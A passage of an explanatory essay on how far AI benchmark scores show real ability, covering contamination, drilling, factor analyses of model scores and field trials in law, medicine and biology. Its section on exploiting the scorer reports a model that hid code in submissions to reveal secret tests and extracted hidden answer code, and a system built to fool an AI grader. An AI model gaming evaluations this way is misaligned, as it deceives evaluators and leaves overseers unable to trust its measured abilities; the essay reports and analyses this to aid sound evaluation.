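where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If d varies as much from model to model as g does, the correlation is 0.71. If the variance of d is three times as large, it is 0.5. But if every developer drills its models equally, d is the same for all of them and the correlation is 1. The scores then put the models in the right order and exaggerate what each of them can do.

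People also drill for tests, as bar exam candidates do. Fodor reports that practising parts of an IQ test raises scores on those parts and makes those scores a poorer guide to performance elsewhere. He argues that the problem is likely to be worse for models, because developers can adapt them to a task much more thoroughly than a person can practise. This seems right, since nobody has time to solve every competition problem ever written, which limits how large d can be among human candidates.

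A better reply is that drilling is harmless if it covers the work that the user wants done. Patel raised the possibility of adding more kinds of task to the training, so that a model practises building good applications as well as winning competitions. A user whose task was among them would hardly need to extrapolate from results on other tasks. But Patel also asked why excelling at competitions doesn't improve a model's judgement. Sutskever answered that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he called "super obvious". He offered no measurements, only the comparison with students and the experience of watching a coding model fix one bug by bringing back another. His account of what companies do is also partly hearsay. The comparison with students plausibly explains why a model's abilities are uneven, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

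### Definitions without use

If someone can explain what a haiku is, we expect them to recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this expectation is justified because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. A person who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake with every example, so a well-chosen question will expose it.

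They put this formally. Let X be the set of all strings of text that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels each string in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f\* is the correct interpretation. Let Fₕ be the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions, S, such that

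if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers every keystone question correctly has therefore understood the concept. The same may not be true of a model, because its interpretation may lie outside Fₕ. If a model answers every keystone question correctly but still has the wrong interpretation, Mancoridis and colleagues say it has Potemkin understanding, named after the villages that were supposedly all façade.

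They conclude that tests designed for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. This condition is stricter than it needs to be. A model could have misunderstandings that no person has, and the test would still work as long as each of them led to a wrong answer on at least one keystone question. Whether they do has to be checked for each test.

To check it, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models then had to apply the same concepts by judging whether something was an example, producing an example that met certain conditions, and editing a text so that it became or stopped being an example. Some of the psychology material came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists labelled it.

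The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Among the concepts that a model had defined correctly, the "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for judging examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them. For judging examples, Mancoridis and colleagues double the error rate so that 1 represents guessing, because a model that guessed would be right about half the time. The models were therefore wrong about 27 or 28 per cent of the time on that task. If A is defining a concept and B is using it correctly, P(B given A, models) was about 0.72 for judging examples and 0.60 for the other two tasks.

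These figures need to be compared with P(B given A, people), which the study doesn't provide. Instead, Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they say nobody who understood the concept would make. Some are convincing. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem that used one, and then acknowledged that its own line did not rhyme. But deciding whether a stranger's Reddit post shows a particular bias takes judgement, and a psychology student who can define the bias might well disagree with the experts in one case out of four. The results show that a correct definition did not guarantee correct use in these models, but not how much weaker a correct definition is as evidence of understanding in a model than in a student.

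A teacher might consider a definition alone too easy a test and also want to see a few examples. When Mancoridis and colleagues also required correct answers to some of the example questions, results on further examples improved only modestly.

They also looked for contradictions within a model, which requires no comparison with people. In one check, a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 per cent of cases, and o3-mini, which reasons before answering, in under 2 per cent. In another check, the models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. This time o3-mini made more errors than GPT-4o (33 per cent, compared with 23). Since the two checks rank these models in opposite orders, neither can be a simple measure of how well a model grasps concepts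 in general.

The inference from score to competence again fails at extrapolation. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95 per cent on a sample of exam questions should score about 95 per cent on other questions from the same exam, but they doubt that this holds for different tasks that involve the same concept.

All seven models in the main experiment are now old, so the rates don't describe current ones, but *PotARCin* (2026) builds on the idea in a new benchmark of abstract puzzles. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tests newer models on abstract puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to ten new cases. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one case in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent. A person who has found the rule should be able to apply it every time, apart from slips.

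Yet the same figures also show that the model was more likely to solve a case if it had solved another from the same puzzle. Its overall accuracy was 63 per cent. If its successes had fallen at random across the cases, it would have solved all ten in only about 1 per cent of the puzzles and would almost never have failed all ten, but it failed all ten in 7 per cent. Someone who saw it solve one case could reasonably raise their estimate for the other nine, but not assume that it had the rule.

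### Exploiting the scorer

A model can also raise its score by exploiting the scoring process instead of doing the task well. This breaks the first link in Kane's chain, because the score no longer reflects the quality of the work. Fodor cites an extreme example in which researchers built a model that gave the same output to every instruction. By manipulating the format of that output, they fooled the grader, GPT-4, about 80 per cent of the time.

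A model can sometimes pass a test without the ability being tested, just by doing what the rules allow. In RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning assignments, both people and models could submit provisional solutions and see their scores. According to Fodor, people had little time to take advantage of this in eight hours. Models could try many slightly different solutions and keep whichever scored best. This made the score a worse measure of skill for models than for people.

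METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol hid code in its provisional submissions that revealed the secret tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

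The estimate of Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on what one does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Each treatment assumes something about how Sol would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that it would have failed every time, and counting it as success assumes that it would always have succeeded. Even leaving the attempts out assumes that Sol would have done as well on those tasks as on others of the same length, which is doubtful if it cheated mostly where it was stuck. Leaving them out also left METR with no results for several of the long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's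 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, so a handful of results can move the estimate by a factor of ten.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. Even the lowest could be too high, because any cheating METR failed to detect would count as honest success. METR could not have found the cheating from the score alone. It had to examine how the model produced its answers, and OpenAI gave it access to Sol's unedited reasoning.

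Sol's cheating doesn't show that it lacked the ability. A law student who steals the answers may still know the law well, and getting hold of secret tests takes some programming skill. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might have produced more honest attempts. The cheating is therefore a reason to disregard the score, but not to assume that Sol's ability is low.

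METR did so, and judged Sol by other evidence. It concluded from the long-term trend and results on other benchmarks that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing systems. But those benchmark results came from OpenAI, and they are open to the same doubt as the time horizon unless someone checked those tests for cheating too. METR's agreement also gave OpenAI the right to review and approve the report, although METR says this changed none of its conclusions.

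## Do models' scores rise and fall together as people's do?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even in different subjects, and their scores correlate more strongly than people's scores on different mental tests do. Contamination, drilling and cheating can raise a model's score on one test without making it better at anything else. If they accounted for most of the differences between models, a good result on one benchmark would be poor evidence of how a model would do on the next. The strong correlations are therefore a reason not to dismiss benchmarks altogether.

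### Models in place of pupils

Researchers can analyse models' scores as Spearman analysed school marks, with models in place of pupils and benchmarks in place of subjects. Burnell, Hao and colleagues did this for 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. Three factors explained 82 per cent of the differences between models. Burnell and colleagues interpreted them as comprehension (33 per cent), language modelling (skill at predicting ordinary text, 31 per cent) and reasoning (17 per cent). Correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51.

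Burnell and colleagues concluded that the models' abilities were "not monolithic". Instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) correlated with better reasoning (0.44) but worse language modelling (−0.50), so the same training may help one ability and harm another. They warned that their statistical model fitted the data rather poorly, as expected with so few language models, although a second method produced much the same factors.

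Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied far more models. They took 3,862 from a public repository and removed near copies, which left 591. They assembled 12 tests from existing benchmarks, covering subjects such as law, health, history and mathematics. The correlations between test scores were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people.

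Part of this difference comes from the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so its scores contain little random error, and random error lowers correlations. Correcting for this error with Ilić and Gignac's reliability figures raises the models' average correlation only from 0.73 to 0.75, but raises the average for people to about 0.61. Some of the tests were also nearly the same. For example, scores on European history and American history correlated at 0.97. Like the makers of human tests, Ilić and Gignac also dropped questions that stronger models were no more likely than weaker ones to answer correctly, which raises the correlations.

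A low correlation can also mislead. The lowest, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test. The typical model got only about 30 per cent of either set right, and guessing would have got 25 per cent, so much of the variation in scores was probably luck. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that the two sets required different abilities.

*ADELE technical blog* treats the disagreement between these two studies, one of which found three factors and the other a single general one, as a sign that researchers have not met the requirements of factor analysis, including a broad enough range of tests. The choice of tests seems to explain much of the disagreement. Burnell and colleagues included several tasks that measured only how well a model predicts text, and these largely make up their language modelling factor. Ilić and Gignac had no such tasks, so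 they could not have found that factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and also found a single factor, which explained 75 per cent of the variance. It took this as evidence that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

### One number for each model

Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks using rank correlation, which measures how similarly two benchmarks order the models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank on a coding benchmark as to its rank on another mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI has built an index based on this agreement.

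The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gives each model one number for general capability. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* sets out the basic formula:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the item response theory formula, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

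The formula assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which set out the framework behind the index, notes that this isn't strictly true, because one model may be better at coding and another at understanding images. It found that the single number still predicted benchmark scores well.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to see what the number leaves out. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was only borderline significant. It gave high weights to tasks in which a model operates a computer or plays the factory-building game Factorio,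 and negative weights to tests of vision and to FrontierMath Tier 4. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on this component and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o scored lowest, so Epoch called it "Claudiness".

Half the variance is a smaller share than the 66 and 75 per cent in the other studies, probably because Epoch's benchmarks are more varied. The true share may be lower still. Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks, and Epoch filled the gaps using the scores of similar models, which tends to make the scores look more closely correlated than they are.

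Epoch also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model at 160, and less well on the others. For cybersecurity, Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks because the general index included almost none. A general index can be an excellent summary of its benchmarks and still be untested in a field they leave out.

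### Do size, age and training data explain the agreement?

Large models tend to do better than small ones at almost everything, and new models better than old ones. Scores on two benchmarks could therefore correlate simply because larger or newer models do better on both.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, checked the effect of model size, using 4,395 openly available models and 19 sets of tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and evaluating logical formulas. He predicted each model's score from its number of parameters (the adjustable weights in its network), then correlated the parts of the scores the prediction missed. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did much the same with release dates, using 19 models and five benchmarks.

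| | Allowing for | Average correlation before and after | Share of variance on the first dimension before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Number of parameters | 0.64, 0.48 | 62%, 49% |
| Krakauer | Release date | 0.82, 0.71 | 90%, 77% |

(The shares for Kearns are the largest eigenvalues he reports divided by the number of task sets.) Models' size and date explain some of the agreement between their scores, but not most of it. In Kearns's data, the remaining agreement is about as strong as the general factor in people.

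Kearns nevertheless regards the main factor in models as a stand-in for size. When he fitted five factors to the raw scores, one explained 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks shared. This factor split into smaller ones in his preferred analysis, which added model size and transformed the scores to allow for their S-shaped relation to ability. But transforming the scores without adding size produced almost the same factors, which explained 41, 37 and 14 per cent of the shared variance, compared with 41, 36 and 14 per cent in the preferred analysis. So adding size can't have caused the split. Size also explained only 47 per cent of the variation in the original main factor.

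Another of his tests is better evidence that scores reflect more than size. He left out one set of tasks at a time and tried to predict the highest results on it. Predictions from the models' size alone had an average squared error of 3.56. Predictions from their results on the other 18 sets were much more accurate, with errors of 1.16 using his method and 1.47 using an older one.

Krakauer claims instead that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models released from September 2024 onwards. He acknowledges that four models are too few for a firm conclusion. With four models and four benchmarks, even unrelated scores would give a first component that accounts for about 60 per cent of the variance on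 average.

He also removed the general factor from the five-benchmark data and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He infers that the general factor conceals specialised abilities that trade off against each other. But all five benchmarks contributed almost equally to the factor, so removing it forces each model's five remaining scores to add up to about zero. The correlations between them must therefore average about −0.25, whatever the models are like. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with advanced science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

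The researchers in these studies could not account for training data in the same way. Krakauer points out that developers train on overlapping collections of internet text and work to improve their results on known benchmarks, and either practice could make scores rise together. Epoch describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only raise that one ability. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want many abilities and developers pay for training in each. Epoch considers the Claude models' scores slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer use, and this did not make the models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

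Whether we live in the deep world or the contingent world doesn't matter for predicting a model's result on another popular benchmark, but it matters a great deal for an unusual task that no developer has trained for. A high index is a reason for optimism about that task in the deep world, but is hardly relevant in the contingent one. As with the child whose parents paid for chess lessons, it matters how the model acquired the skill. Epoch suggests looking for an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether it correlates with the general dimension. This is difficult for outsiders, who don't know what is unusual for a model because they don't know what was in its training data.

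Testing predictions may be a better way than counting factors to decide how many numbers we need. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) also tests whether several factors predict a benchmark left out of the analysis better than a single index does. According to its subtitle, the structural and predictive tests give different results for economic benchmarks. This can happen because a second factor can be real but too small or too poorly measured to improve a prediction.

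The published correlations also overstate how closely benchmarks agree on the models most users choose between. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will come out in the same order on almost any benchmark. This month's leading models span a much narrower range, and restriction of range lowers correlations among models just as it does among employees. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.73 across all models, and the leading models vary only half as much on the first benchmark, the correlation among the leading models will be about 0.47. A benchmark that can tell a 2023 model from a 2026 one may therefore be a poor way to choose between two from the same month.

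### A perfect correlation and a wrong prediction

Even if the correlations among models were perfect, a reader still couldn't interpret a model's score as if a person had earned it. Suppose that three models take an exam and then do the related job, with both marked out of 100. People who take the exam usually score 10 points lower at the job. The figures are invented:

| Exam score | What the model scores at the job | What a person with that exam score would score at the job |
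|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 50 |
| 75 | 20 | 65 |
| 90 | 30 | 80 |

The correlation between the models' exam and job scores is exactly 1. The models rank in the same order on both, and each extra 15 points on the exam goes with an extra 10 at the job. But anyone who predicts the models' job scores from the relation found in people will overestimate them by 40, 45 and 50 points. The best model is worse at the job than a person who scored 60 on the exam.

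A correlation stays the same if every model's job score falls by the same amount, or if all the differences between their job scores shrink in the same proportion, so it can't show how well any model does the job. In the earlier example, equal drilling likewise kept the models in the same order while exaggerating what each could do. High correlations are good evidence that a higher score means a better model, but the better model may still do legal work badly.

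The correlation is useful to someone who has seen the models' results at the job. For these three,

job score = 2/3 × exam score − 30

so a fourth model with 84 on the exam should score about 26. This is a prediction from models to a model, with models as the reference group, and nothing in Brooks's argument forbids it. It does require somebody to have measured the job. The factor analyses measured only benchmarks, and benchmarks mostly consist of tasks that are easy to mark. Epoch AI cautions that recent progress may have been slower on tasks where it is hard to check whether an answer is right, because such tasks are less suitable for reinforcement learning. Much of what lawyers do is of that kind.

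### Measurement invariance

Psychologists met a similar problem when they compared groups of people. If students in two countries take the same mathematics test in translation, a lower average in one country could mean weaker mathematics or a clumsy translation. Before comparing the averages, one needs to know that the test measures ability in the same way in both groups. This condition is measurement invariance. For people and models it would require that, at every level of ability θ,

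P(answers given θ, people) = P(answers given θ, models)

Once we know how able a test-taker is, knowing whether it is a person or a model should not help us predict its answers.

Researchers can check whether a question is equally hard for people and models by comparing test-takers who did equally well on the rest of the test. Suppose that, among those who got 70 per cent of the other questions right, 85 per cent of the people but only 40 per cent of the models answered this one correctly. The question is then harder for models than for people with the same score, and psychologists would say it shows differential item functioning.

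To check a set of tests, they usually write each score as

score on test i = τᵢ + λᵢ × θ + a part specific to test i

Here λᵢ is the test's loading, as in Spearman's table, and τᵢ is the score that someone of average ability (θ = 0) should get. The researchers fit this model to both groups at once and make it stricter in stages. First they require only that the same tests go with the same factors in each group, then that the loadings be equal, and finally that the values of τᵢ be equal as well. If the model fits clearly worse after one of these steps, that kind of equality does not hold.

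The last step matters most when comparing a model with a person. Equal loadings would mean that a given difference in ability produces the same difference in scores in both groups. But unless the values of τᵢ are equal too, the same score can stand for different abilities. If we treat the invented exam and job as two tests of one ability, the three models meet neither condition, because their job scores are lower than people's at the same exam score and rise more slowly as exam scores increase. Finding a general factor among models does not complete even the first step, which requires comparable data on people.

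Such a comparison would be hard to carry out. It needs many independent models, and those on public leaderboards are often variants of one another. The leaderboard that Kearns used had 4,576 models but only 64 architectures. The method also needs some questions that work the same way for people and models, so that researchers can match the two groups on ability. If training data had made every question easier for models to the same extent, matching on the rest of the test would not reveal this, because the models would just look more able. Even if checks on the questions found no difference between the groups, exam scores could still relate differently to job performance in people and in models.

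Some failures are obvious without statistics. ScienceBlog, reporting on Stanford's *2026 AI Index Report*, said that leading models matched or beat people on PhD-level science questions, yet could fail to read a clock with hands. People find the clock far easier than the science. If a model does better on the science, the order of difficulty is reversed, and no single scale with fixed difficulties can describe both groups. Developers may well have improved clock reading since April, but fixing one known gap would not show that the rest of the test is invariant.

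### Should machines take human tests?

Sühr and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that it is an "ontological error" to interpret a model's results on an intelligence or personality test as evidence of human-like traits. Test makers base a psychological test on a theory about people and calibrate it on a particular human population, so using it outside that population requires new evidence that it still measures the same thing. Sühr and colleagues say that nobody has supplied that evidence for LLMs, and that contamination and sensitivity to small changes in the prompt make the interpretation still more doubtful.

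A program's score on an intelligence test can reflect its programmer's reasoning more than its own. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) recalls a 1960s example called ANALOGY. The developers of such programs could look at the tasks in a human intelligence test, work out how to solve them, and write the solution into the program. Chollet proposed testing how well a system acquires new skills, and leaving out what psychologists call crystallised abilities, which depend on knowledge already learned.

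In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. They argue that the definition should start from what psychologists know about people, because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Their framework is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. They adapted psychologists' tests of these abilities to score GPT-4 and GPT-5.

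The result was very uneven. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) summarises the models as strong in areas that depend on knowledge but with critical deficits elsewhere, above all in storing long-term memories. This profile would be bizarre in a person, because nobody could learn as much law as GPT-5 knows without being able to form new memories. A model can, because it acquires its knowledge in training, and its weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Knowing a lot and being able to form new memories therefore go together in people for a reason that doesn't apply to machines. Both models are now old, and the profile may have changed.

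How much an uneven profile affects the overall score depends on how the scores for each area are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence means being adequate in every area, since an extreme weakness in one usually impairs a person badly. It compares results under a range of averages that penalise weak areas to different degrees. Suppose a system scores 90 in nine areas and 10 in the tenth. The ordinary average is 82. The geometric average, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is 72. The harmonic average, which is ten divided by the sum of the reciprocals, is 50. Which is best depends on the work. If the tenth area is memory, 82 is probably fairest for a job translating single sentences, but even 50 is too high for one that involves looking after a client's case for a year.

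The objection applies less to Hendrycks and colleagues than their choice of tests suggests. The usual mistake is to assume that a model with a high score on one human test also has the other abilities that a person with that score would have. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the broad abilities separately, and so found that one was missing. They still have to assume that a test of memory, for example, covers memory in models as well as it does in people, and it is fair to ask for new evidence of that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the definition doesn't specify whether a system qualifies if it performs only when someone prompts it.

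Tests designed for people may also leave out exactly the abilities a model lacks, since test makers have little use for questions that nearly everyone gets right. *ADELE technical blog* makes the related point that AI may need a different range of tests from people, just as children need different tests from adults. The case for new tests is therefore strong, but the old ones can still be useful. If a model fails a fair test of memory, its user ought to know, even if the test was written for people.

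*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a compromise in which researchers would give people and AI systems the same tasks in ten areas of cognition, then plot where each system falls within the range of human scores in each area. This replaces an assumed human standard with a measured one. The paper recommends further scrutiny even for a system that beats everyone in the sample in all ten areas, because no practical sample includes the full range of what people can do.

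### Do models fail where people would?

Users can cope with a machine's uneven abilities if they know where it will fail. People expect a machine to fail on the tasks they find hard themselves, but in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, the difficulty of a school mathematics problem for people barely predicted whether ChatGPT would solve it. Lexin Zhou and colleagues reached a more mixed conclusion in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024). They compared the mistakes of several families of models on tasks that included addition, anagrams and science questions with how difficult people found each item.

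On the whole, what was easy for people was also easy for the models. The range of difficulty may explain the apparent conflict with the result for ChatGPT. An addition can involve two digits or dozens, while multiple-choice problems for schoolchildren vary much less in difficulty, and a narrow range weakens a correlation. But Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty so low that users could trust the models completely. The models still made mistakes on easy items after developers had made them larger and trained them to follow instructions.

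Older models in the study often avoided questions, but the newer ones, which were larger and more heavily trained, tended to give plausible but wrong answers instead, and people checking the answers often missed the mistakes. An avoided question does little harm because the user can see that it still needs an answer.

An overall link between difficulty and errors may not help a user much, because people tend to check the work they think is hard. Suppose a model gets 5 per cent of 900 easy tasks and 40 per cent of 100 hard tasks wrong. It fails more often on the hard tasks, as the user would expect. But if she checks only the hard tasks and finds every mistake in them, she catches 40 mistakes and misses the 45 in the easy tasks.

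The models Zhou and colleagues tested have since been replaced, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. As a model improves, both kinds of mistake become rarer, but the user's problem doesn't necessarily shrink in proportion. If the rates in the example fell to 1 per cent for easy tasks and 2 per cent for hard ones, the model would make 11 mistakes instead of 85, but nine of them would be in the tasks she doesn't check.

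## What happened when high-scoring models were given the work?

We can predict how well a model will do a job from its exam score only if someone has measured both. Since 2023, researchers have tested models on legal drafting, medical advice, laboratory biology, software repairs, freelance commissions and AI research. The models often did worse than their scores suggested, but some abilities carried over well. On the freelance commissions, the best result rose from 2.5 per cent to about 41 per cent in just over a year.

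A model's work can fall short of its test score for three reasons. The model may lack an ability that the work requires. It may have the ability, but the user may fail to draw it out, for example by not mentioning a symptom. Or the work may require something the test didn't measure, such as writing code that other programmers can maintain. These reasons can overlap. If the test left something out, that explains why the score didn't predict the shortfall, but we still don't know whether the model could have supplied what was missing if asked.

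Different experiments can help show why a high-scoring model fails at the work. Researchers can check whether users are the problem by giving the same task to the model alone. They can check whether the test leaves something out by comparing the test's score for a piece of work with the judgment of somebody who would have to use it. A lack of ability is the hardest to establish, because poor instructions or tools can also make a capable model fail. The best evidence is that the model keeps failing even with generous help.

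### From the bar exam to legal work

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in about the top 10 per cent of candidates. OpenAI gave no source for the percentile, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. Martínez, in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, found that the claim roughly matched a chart for candidates who took the Illinois exam in February. Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates.

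GPT-4's reported score was 298 out of 400. Its percentile depends on whom one compares it with:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | about 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 15th |

The paper's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile among people who passed, instead of the 45th, but the other figures support the 45th. About 31 per cent of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark, and about 62 per cent score below GPT-4. The share of successful candidates who score below GPT-4 is therefore (62 − 31) ÷ (100 − 31), or 45 per cent.

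Martínez also doubted the essay score itself. The lawyers who ran the simulated exam marked the essays without the official guidelines or the training that bar examiners receive, and at first they knew which answers were GPT-4's. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 scored almost the same in the repeat (75.6 per cent) as in the original (75.7 per cent), but its score depended partly on the instructions it was given. When it was simply asked to answer the question, it got 70.9 per cent right. When the instructions included sample questions and answers, it got 79.5 per cent right, which moved it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time candidates on that part.

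GPT-4 still passed after these corrections, since its score was 28 points above the usual pass mark. Martínez's study replaces an inflated score with a more accurate one but doesn't show how well GPT-4 would have done a lawyer's work, so it cannot identify any of the three causes of a gap between scores and work.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do six legal tasks with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, with a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or without AI. Both systems improved the quality of the students' work, and students were more productive on five of the six tasks. Some of the ability that models show in exams therefore did carry over to drafting and analysis when students used them. But o1-preview also introduced some made-up material. A multiple-choice score could not have revealed this problem, because the answers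 leave no room for an invented case. The tasks were closer to legal work than an exam is, but they did not include meeting clients or appearing in court.

### Medical advice and the people who ask for it

A model's ability to answer correctly is of little use if the user doesn't get the answer. Bean and colleagues tested whether users do in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), an experiment with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read descriptions of medical problems, then had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and say what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home.

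The researchers also gave the ten scenarios directly to the models. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 per cent. They did no better on either measure than the people without a model.

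Because the study has both sets of results, one can see roughly where the errors came from:

| | Models' own errors | Further loss with a user |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a relevant condition | 5 points | at least 60 points |
| Choosing what to do | 44 points | at least 12 points |

When users tried to name a condition, nearly all the problems came from the interaction between the user and the model. Users left out important details and did not always adopt the model's correct suggestions. When users had to choose what to do, the models' own errors were the larger problem.

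The users don't deserve all the blame for the loss. A doctor expects patients to leave things out and asks about them. A medical exam question supplies the patient's age, the symptoms and how long they have lasted, so a candidate can get full marks without being able to take a history. A model that gets the important symptom only if the user volunteers it may lack an ability that the exam doesn't test. The experiment shows that the conversation failed, but not how much of the failure more questions from the model would have prevented. The participants were also acting out illnesses they didn't have, and all three models are now old.

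### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether models that do well on biology benchmarks help beginners with physical work. Leading models had outperformed experts on some of these benchmarks, raising the worry that they might help untrained people make dangerous viruses. The researchers chose models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI partly for their strong scores.

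The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the laboratory techniques involved. From June to August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the models. All participants worked alone on five tasks, with no protocols and no teacher. The main outcome was whether they completed three tasks that represent the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

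Only 4 of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). This is weak evidence that the models were no help, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with models and 19 per cent without. Starting from 6.6 per cent, doubling the odds of success would raise the rate to only about 12 per cent, and the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting that increase.

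The results were more encouraging on less demanding outcomes. In the cell culture task, which involved keeping cells alive and growing, 69 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without (P = 0.059). People with models also finished this task about six days earlier on average. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the last four tasks. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a slight harm as well as a large benefit.

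Hong and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks leave out part of laboratory work, or that beginners failed to get information the models could have given them. They have some evidence for both. Benchmark questions use experts' vocabulary, and a beginner may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. About 40 per cent of the people with models never uploaded a picture for a model to analyse. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to move your hands.

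The models also lacked some of the ability required, and often recommended the wrong DNA fragments and reagents for the cloning task. The trial's results don't show how much each of these problems contributed. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture, but they may have asked more questions because they were struggling, so this doesn't show that skilful use is unimportant. A third group, made up of trained biologists using the same models, would have helped to separate the models' limits from the beginners'.

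Between the second week and the eighth, participants who had a model became less convinced that it helped them. Those without one, who had no experience of using the models for this work, became more convinced that a model would have helped.

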